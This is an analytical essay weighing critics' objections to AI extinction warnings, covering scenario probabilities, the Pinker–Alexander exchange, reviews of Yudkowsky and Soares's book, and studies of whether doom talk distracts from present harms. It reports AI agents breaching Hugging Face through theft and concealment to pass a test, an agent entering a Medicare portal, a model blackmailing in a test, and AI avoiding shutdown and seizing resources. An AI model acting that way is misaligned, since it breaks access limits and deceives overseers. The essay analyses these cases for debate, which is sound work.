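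How low a probability to start with depends on the experience behind the feeling of absurdity. Almost everyone has seen dozens of emails promising a fortune from a stranger, so the feeling that the next one is ridiculous is very reliable. Nobody has experience of machines that outthink people, so the feeling that they are ridiculous is much less reliable. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, however, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months. A reader who finds that absurd is drawing on real knowledge of supply chains and concrete, and the scenario needs an explanation of why robots would build so much faster.

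### Ten steps or ten routes

In an essay on AI, Pinker wrote that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out" in the imagination. A writer can easily add a spy, a leaked memo and a biological weapon, but each addition makes the whole story less likely. A story can therefore be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

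The overall probability can be much higher if the disaster can happen in several ways. Suppose there are ten independent routes to it, each with a 3 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 per cent, so the chance that at least one happens is about 26 per cent. In this example, a reader who finds every route very unlikely should still accept about a one in four chance of disaster.

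*AI 2027*, like any scenario with a plot, is a chain of steps. The general claim that AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on any one chain. Stuart Russell mentioned new pathogens and nuclear early-warning systems, and an AI could also take the land and energy that people need to live. A critic who shows that the biological weapons in one scenario wouldn't work has shown only that this one route fails.

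These routes aren't independent, however, because nearly all of them require a misaligned AI system that is more capable than people and that people have failed to stop. Suppose the chance of reaching that point is 20 per cent, and each of ten routes from there has a 10 per cent chance of leading to extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so from there is about 65 per cent, so the total risk is 0.2 × 0.65, or 13 per cent. Adding another hundred routes could not raise the total above 20 per cent. If a critic can show that the chance of reaching that point is really 1 per cent, the total is below 1 per cent, however many routes there are.

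A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a published scenario assumes that the catastrophe can happen only in that way. Often the critic also assumes that the steps are independent, as Marcus did when he gave eight events a probability of 5 per cent each. The election forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and got about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages showed that he had support that would also help him through the later ones.

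Those who count routes also make assumptions. They have to believe that each route has a 3 per cent chance, and anyone can invent a tenth route as easily as a tenth step. Splitting "an engineered virus" into three kinds of virus at 3 per cent each would add about 4 points to the total without adding any danger. The argument is most vulnerable at the steps before the routes divide, and the better critics focus on them.

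### Whether superintelligence is a fairy tale

One of Newport's readers complained that news stories "never describe HOW AI is going to kill us all", since an AI system has no body with which to poison crops or shoot anyone. Another reader answered that a hostile superintelligence could shut down electricity, water and telecommunications, after which food would run out within weeks and most people would starve within months. This describes a way AI could kill most people, though it would probably leave survivors. A full explanation also has to cover how the system becomes so capable and why it would act against people.

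Newport disputes the capability that the scenarios assume. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, and nobody knows whether they are possible. He argues that if they are, they are many key innovations away, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He says AI companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will work out how to improve themselves, which he calls a warmed-over version of an idea that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

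The idea's age doesn't count against it. People talked about travelling to the Moon for centuries before anyone went. Newport's claim that nobody knows how to make the idea real is more serious, but it sets a standard that AI research has rarely met. The engineers who built GPT-4 could not have said beforehand which abilities it would have. They found out by training a bigger model and testing it. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the best models scored below 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Another replied that benchmarks test well-contained knowledge and don't measure raw intelligence.

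Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in November. That was not a test of contained knowledge. It doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, and there is no similar way to check a plan for running a country. But it makes Newport's "many, many key technical innovations" look vague, because his essay doesn't name any of them and a reader can't tell whether any have already happened.

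The other half of Newport's essay is better. He writes that OpenAI took a common kind of AI agent, removed its restrictions and released a large number of them with poor containment, to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport thinks that belief in superintelligence makes the companies careless, and he wants someone to intervene. A person could accept all of this and also think the extinction scenarios are right.

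### The Pinker and Alexander exchange

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has mocked AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. An essay he adapted from the book lists AI that will "turn us into raw materials" among what he called the fashionable terrors of the age, alongside nanobots and teenagers with a virus. On 20 September 2026, after some of Pinker's posts on social media, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to meet Pinker anywhere, at any time.

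Pinker declined six days later in the online magazine Quillette. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that debates in front of an audience are a "spectator sport" and reward whoever has the best one-liners. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by his view that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw materials. The paperclip maximiser is an odd first example, since Bostrom invented it to illustrate a principle and nobody offers it as a prediction.

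The first of the letter's four arguments is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that what it can do also depends on knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also argued that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and admitted that he had underestimated what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

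Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and joked that he had proposed one because California law forbids duels. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He argued that his case needs nothing more philosophical than the observation that "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3", and that if the same process continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people.

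Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2019, when GPT-2 was new, Pinker doubted that such systems would get much further. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted a debate between the two camps about GPT-3. Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that such models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that the AI systems of the time couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".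 By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker's wrong prediction counts against his argument because it followed from that argument. He had reasoned that a model could not meaningfully become "more intelligent", and so expected no general improvement. Alexander also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on a wide range of tests, from grammar to software engineering. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated skills, a model's score on one test would do little to predict its score on another.

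Alexander's best reply is a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which pretends to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. It argues that "larger" has no clear meaning, since some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake is long but low. But a cruise ship is larger than a person. A comparison that is vague between similar things can still be clear between very different ones.

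Pinker loses the argument over whether AI can become smarter than people in a useful sense, but his point about observation and experiment holds. A machine can't work out how a new drug affects the liver by thinking alone, and the proofs of 2026 don't count against him here because mathematics doesn't require experiments. The need for experiments limits how fast a superintelligence could learn about the world, which gives people time to react. It doesn't protect them from a system that is much better than they are at hacking, persuasion and planning, because an AI doesn't have to know everything to defeat them.

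Alexander's argument has a gap. He admits that AI improvement will eventually level off and says nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human ability. That is right, but it also means nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling far above human ability. An AI slightly better than the best people would be a formidable rival, but people would have some chance of containing it. Most scenarios that end in extinction depend on an AI that is far better.

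The scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous rely on the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip case. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that it takes no consciousness or desire for power, only "competence aimed at a goal". In 2022 Pinker mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that one commenter quoted under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* to complain that Pinker hadn't understood the other side. People want to dominate because of how humans evolved, and Pinker is right that a computer program has no such history, but the scenarios don't depend on an AI having one.

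Pinker had also asked in *Enlightenment Now* how a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. The usual reply is that the machine would understand the request but not care. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained this with an example Yudkowsky uses. Evolution shaped people to have as many surviving children as possible. Most people who know this do not arrange their lives around it, because they never wanted what evolution was selecting for.

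Arepo (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. The pseudonymous writer, who has no professional expertise in the field but had recently spent 200 to 300 hours studying it, thinks the concept is so murky that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction. The essay also groups the concept with other sweeping claims that people made before they had data, most of which turned out wrong. One of the murky terms is "capable." Most AI systems today pursue goals without trying to gather power, and a defender who says they aren't capable enough yet ought to say how capable they have to be.

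In the breach of Hugging Face, the agents used theft and concealment only to pass a test. This fits instrumental convergence and is some evidence against the idea that a harmless goal makes a system harmless. But the agents did not try to preserve themselves or keep lasting control. Those intermediate aims matter most for extinction, and the evidence that a system will pursue them by itself is much weaker.

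Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November. It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which the AI releases biological weapons in the world's big cities and uses drones to hunt down people in bunkers and submarines. Pinker argues that this is more than a thought experiment because Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. That is a fair point, since it is reasonable for readers to connect a story and a probability published by the same writer.

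Pinker then gets the date wrong. He says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that the scenario's authors considered 2027, then six weeks away, the most likely year. They meant the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. He does add that their median estimates were later.

He also called numerical estimates of doom "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins gave Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and deducted half a point for taking fifty pages to do so. Robbins noted that the dispute obscured the two men's agreement that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander acknowledged the reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*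 and was unsure what etiquette required him to do next.

### Sable and the charge that nothing could refute it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, came out in September 2025. Its thesis is that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the book became a bestseller. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity.

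Reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The New York Times, the novelist Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and said following its digressions was like being shut in a room with annoying students on their first mushrooms. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found the book clear but its conclusions hard to swallow. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker called it rambling and condescending and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case based on evidence. New Scientist's Jacob Aron found the argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

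Marche objects to how the book reads. The authors earned some of that criticism by explaining their case with parables, but a badly told argument can be correct. The Guardian's reviewer usefully separated the clarity of the argument from the difficulty of believing its conclusion, leaving readers to decide whether to apply the absurdity heuristic. Becker's objection needs an answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer Sable as a prediction. They say that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the path. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. The example works because physics makes every path end in the same way. The dispute is about whether every path from superintelligence ends in extinction, so the ice cube illustrates their claim but doesn't support it.

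Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest case against the book's method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They aren't neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. In the chapter that argues for misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI named Mink, but found effectively no research on real AI systems. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, the book's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

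The book's online appendix lists real incidents as evidence that AI systems have alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are very human. They also object to the book's claim that an AI's friendliness tells us little because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

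The comparison with the colleague is misleading, because nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for appearing kind. A better comparison is a job interview, where nearly every applicant is polite, so politeness is weak evidence about who will steal from the till. But the three have found a real problem. If bad behaviour counts in favour of a theory, its absence has to count against the theory at least slightly. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

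Suppose a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that current training produces dangerous goals. Suppose also that the chance of catching an AI system doing something seriously hostile in a given year is 20 per cent if training does produce such goals and 5 per cent if it doesn't. A year with such an incident raises the reader's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, and a year without one lowers it to about 46. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but it is still evidence, as Barnett and colleagues argue. After ten quiet years the estimate would be down to about 15 per cent, so a reader who still held it at 50 would be ignoring the evidence.

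Several readers of the essay defended arguments that rest on logic. One wrote that a system may not show some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its trainers, until it is capable enough to do it well, and that when researchers produce such behaviour in a weak model, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This makes the theory hard to test early, but its defenders should still say what they expect to see in the meantime. Another reader thought the dispute about alien drives was irrelevant, since a human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous as a superintelligence.

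Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like a child's learning than like evolution. Children raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending at interest is wrong will think so too. This weakens the analogy with evolution a good deal, but it does not remove the worry that trainers reward what they can see, since a child praised for seeming honest may learn honesty or may learn to avoid getting caught.

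The most important disagreement is about whether people get more than one try at making powerful AI safe. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and that AI systems will also pass through a long middle period in which people can watch for faults and fix them. OpenAI made its models more obedient in this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

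The essay came out eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both sides can cite the incident. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, which is how Barnett and colleagues expected safety to improve. But OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face told it, Singal adds, and fixing faults one at a time works only if the company notices them.

The charge of unfalsifiability fits some scenarios better than others. Kokotajlo's team made dated predictions in *AI 2027* and has published its misses, so readers can check the scenario against events. The book offers much less to check. Newport's essay has the same weakness, since "many, many key technical innovations away" gives no date and no test that a future AI system could pass to prove him wrong.

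## The objection that the warnings serve the companies

Some critics focus less on the argument than on the people who make it. They say that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, and they give different explanations of how.

The most common charge is that the warnings are advertising. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who used it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The argument is that a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and investors will pay a lot for a share in it. On the right, Breitbart's Bokhari has also called the doom talk marketing.

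Other critics think the people giving the warnings are sincere but got their fears from a small subculture. A computer scientist at Georgetown University made this argument in a New York Times essay that the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) republished. James O'Sullivan also traced the fears to this subculture in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, written for Noema magazine. Zack Korman, the security entrepreneur whom Broad and Metz quoted, thinks the worriers imagine a "machine god".

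The third charge is that extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She says it doesn't matter for her purposes whether the chief executives believe it. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues Hanna and Muldowney (2026) combine all three charges in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They describe a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, call its fears the narrative of Big Tech, and recommend an interview in which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says the doom talk is meant to distract people.

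Critics make similar charges from different political premises. Those on the left distrust large companies, which they think use fear to attract money and escape regulation. Donald Trump, who called the warnings a hoax, thought they helped China and his opponents at home. If the warnings hold American companies back, as he feared, they are poor advertising for those companies. The left is also divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, David Futrelle told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Talking Points Memo observed that mostly left-leaning critics had reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation by saying they didn't believe it, and thought this reaction too comfortable.

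### What a motive can show

An AI company that warns about the dangers of AI may benefit from the warning, so it deserves less trust than a source with nothing to gain. But its motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and someone still has to examine the evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a company would issue warnings equally often whether or not the danger was serious, because warnings attract investors, its warning should leave the reader at 10 per cent. Now suppose that a researcher who loses money by speaking out would be five times as likely to do so if the danger were serious. The researcher's warning raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. A critic who proves that this researcher was advertising brings the reader back to 10 per cent, but no lower, because a dishonest warning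 doesn't make the danger less likely.

Coxon is close to the researcher in this example, since he gave up shares by resigning. But Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that resigning can also lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though it adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. A big company will also employ a few terrified people whatever the facts are, so a single resignation should shift a reader's odds by less than five to one.

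Anthropic's own warnings are harder to weigh. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale said that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". A company uses its prospectus to tell investors what could go wrong, partly because they can sue if it hides something, so the warning is probably not an advertisement. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic believes the danger is serious, since lawyers put every danger they can think of into such documents.

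Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", Prospect reports. Hinton isn't selling an AI product, and he is warning people about the work that won him a Nobel prize. Ball's point about the myth of genius could still apply, because a man who thinks his invention may end the world must think it very important. But vanity could just as easily lead him to predict that AI will cure every disease.

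The sceptics have motives too. The Georgetown professor's essay quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as an example of moderation, for saying that science fiction about AI is "not useful" to industry or governments, but doesn't mention that Nvidia sells the chips that companies would buy fewer of in a slowdown. Nick Clegg, a prominent sceptic, was president of global affairs at Meta when he voiced his doubts about futuristic predictions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the risks of their products. Given that record, a reader who judges by motive should distrust Huang more than Amodei.

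Talking Points Memo credits Gary Marcus with a better reason to discount insiders than their motives. Most of them know very little about the fields in which they imagine the extinction taking place. Training language models teaches a person nothing about how a virus spreads. So insiders' opinions should count for more on whether AI will outgrow human control than on whether it could then kill everyone.

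### Whether the warnings help the companies

Coxon expected the marketing charge and denied it in his resignation post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added, as Axios reported, that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. An advertiser would deny the charge too, so his denial proves little. Hubinger's history is better evidence. La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026) reports that in 2022, when he worked at a little-known nonprofit, he told an audience in Berkeley that an AI which believed it could kill us would simply do so. Few people noticed. Because he already held the view then, he can't have invented it to help Anthropic sell shares four years later.

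The evidence for the charge is mainly about investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that in January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and that 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The warnings didn't frighten those investors away, but the timing doesn't show that the essay attracted them, since companies negotiate deals of that size over weeks or months, and Anthropic also had fast-growing sales. Swoboda and colleagues looked at an earlier jump in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after the release of ChatGPT. They found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the increase. They thought ChatGPT itself was the simpler explanation, and that it had probably caused the fear as well.

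In September 2026, most of the visible effects of the warnings were bad for the companies. Lennard, who is suspicious of the warnings, acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many members of Congress had called for new AI regulation, although Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reported that executives at American corporations had begun to wonder whether frightened employees would use AI less. Big Technology expected the warnings to strengthen calls for pauses on data centres and possibly to damage the share sales of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

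Some of those effects may not last, and a law can help the companies it regulates, because a large company can afford safety tests and lawyers that a small rival can't. O'Sullivan argues that the leaders of AI companies use the danger to present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians. As Seymour describes the reasoning, if somebody is going to build the dangerous machine anyway, it had better be a careful company, which needs a lot of money to get there first. Fears about AI were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

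That kind of warning serves the companies because it ends with a reason to build faster, whereas Coxon's ended with an accusation against his employer. The slowdown that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for later that week would cost them money, but it could also protect their lead if they wrote the terms themselves. Critics can judge how serious they are by whether they support binding rules that outsiders enforce.

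Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. His best objection is to the idea of misalignment itself, and it would matter just as much if AI companies had nothing to gain from the warnings. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers say that a model "wants" something because this is a convenient way to predict its output, and then they treat the description as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as survival.

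This argument isn't strong, though, for the same reason that Pinker's remark about a lust for domination wasn't. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but you will lose to it if you plan as if it had no aims. Seymour would need to show that a system without an inner life can't resist being shut down.

### Inherited beliefs

The Georgetown professor rejects the marketing explanation. In his account, Yudkowsky joined a group of technological optimists called the Extropians as a teenager in the 1990s, then came to fear the superintelligence they hoped for, and his readers called themselves rationalists. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor, and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly led a weekly reading group on his work. The professor therefore thinks Altman and Amodei are repeating what their circle takes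 for granted when they talk about transforming the world, and have not necessarily seen anything frightening in the laboratory.

O'Sullivan adds that effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for much of the research on AI safety and encouraged its followers to work in governments and laboratories. He compares the rationalists' writing to medieval theology, calling it "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from real AI systems, though he accepts that it clarified some questions that later policy work took up.

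Much of this history is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the danger. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion because he believed in a divine harmony of the heavens, and he correctly found that the planets move in ellipses. A shared origin does reduce the number of independent witnesses, as it did with the 241 language models. Ten people who read the same essays and go to the same parties count for little more than one witness, and Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks worked at the same company.

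But the worry also occurs outside the subculture. I. J. Good was writing about it before Yudkowsky was born, and O'Sullivan traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. Hinton came to it after a career building neural networks, and the 5 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey came from machine learning researchers in general. The subculture may explain why some people put the risk at 50 per cent instead of 5, but it doesn't explain why so few put it at zero.

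The safety movement's record of predictions also gives its warnings some weight. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, said in an article carried by La Nación that he hadn't taken Amodei seriously when Amodei predicted that AI would take over software engineering. AI now writes Lambert's code. He called the movement's foresight remarkable, but warned that being right about recent trends doesn't make its more speculative predictions right, and that a decade of success can give people a god complex.

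The software engineer Ian Duncan makes the most useful version of the charge in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), although much of the essay is about the community's sex lives and its abuses. He accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but objects that the people who build AI systems and those who judge their safety belong to one circle of about 40 or 50 close acquaintances, with no rules for conflicts of interest. He wants compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside oversight. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent should want these safeguards even more than he does.

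Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, thinks the inherited belief makes AI companies careless. If they define superintelligence as an AI clever enough to get past any security control, their only hope is to give it the right goals. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who said almost exactly this. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to a public inbox.

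Korman is right that the definition assumes what people need to prove. No real system can get past every control, and a very capable one might still fail against a network it can't reach. The breach also shows how poor OpenAI's ordinary security was. It is weaker evidence that fear of extinction was to blame, since companies that don't worry about extinction also neglect security and report breaches late. A company that took the extinction scenarios seriously would also have strong reason to contain its agents while they are still weak enough to be contained.

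### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Korman's complaint is one form of the distraction charge, with security as the neglected problem. O'Sullivan's list includes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and the people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse all day to teach AI systems to recognise them. The Georgetown professor imagines Ford's cars catching fire while its chief executive talks about how unprepared society is for flying cars. The comparison leaves out that AI companies are building the technology they warn about, and that some of their engineers have resigned over it.

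If the charge is true, talking about extinction does some harm, but that doesn't make extinction any less likely. A person who puts the danger at 10 per cent would willingly accept the harm, while someone who puts it at one in a million would not. Part of the charge is that people who hear about extinction care less about everything else, and researchers can test that.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with opening sentences about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about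 benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

| Effect of reading the extinction headlines on | February | May | June |
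|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The headlines made people take catastrophe a little more seriously, and in February they also made people take immediate harms more seriously. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and anyone who tests 69 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent threshold can expect three or four apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the threshold, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Even a real fall might be harmless,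 because someone who has just read about human extinction may rate the impact of a biased hiring program lower by comparison without caring less about it. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

The June experiment was partly a replication of the first two, and no replication by another team is known. The experiments tested the effect of five headlines on one afternoon, not of five years of headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space and congressional committees have limited time for hearings. Hoes allowed for this in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction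 in individual readers but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Warnings of extinction may not even be good at holding people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote that campaigns built around extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. That was ten months before Coxon resigned. His posts did prompt politicians to act, but it is unclear whether they will still be acting in a year.

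The evidence about lawmakers is thin, and the two sides read the same document differently. O'Sullivan says that the Biden administration's executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but put its most forceful obligations on companies training very large models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order as proof that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and job losses. Both descriptions can be true, and O'Sullivan's is the more telling, because a duty to report to the government matters more than a mention. But Swoboda and colleagues also have the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. If talk of extinction had captured the state's politics, he would have done the reverse. (Risto Uuk, the second of the paper's named researchers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023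 letter asking for a pause. This is a reason to check the example, and the veto did happen.)

Newspapers up to the autumn of 2024 mentioned societal harms seven times as often as existential ones, so extinction had not crowded them out by then. Lennard's own evidence supports the same conclusion for the following two years. She describes a consensus across party lines against data centres and AI in classrooms, which grew while Amodei and others were giving their warnings. Extinction filled the news in the week of Coxon's resignation, but even then, according to Hindustan Times, about half the customers of Ketryx, which makes compliance software for medical devices, raised worries about AI. Its staff decided to review all their risk-management systems. The mistake they had in mind was a patient being injected with the wrong drug.

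## The objection that past predictions of doom failed

Some critics of the warnings point to past predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution or running out of coal and oil would end civilisation. Since civilisation is still here, they conclude that AI won't end it either.

Ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, reviewed a century of predictions of doom. He begins with British fears after the First World War and H. G. Wells's belief after the Second that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". He then covers the nuclear fears of around 1980 and later fears about Japan, China and terrorism, some of which people also called existential. When those faded, he writes, "cosmic alarmists were left with AI".

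Newspaper columnists make the same case more briefly. According to The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), dire predictions have accompanied "every so-called dangerous advance". Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings". TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* lists grey goo (tiny self-copying machines that eat all living things), Frankenfoods and killer bots, and forecasts that in 30 years somebody will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Its columnist concedes that the latest alarms, unlike earlier ones, come from the people building the technology.

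The economist Miron is more modest in *Will AI Destroy the World?* He recalls the 1960s panic about automation, when people expected mass unemployment and got new industries instead. He allows that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it". The useful question is what odds the history supports.

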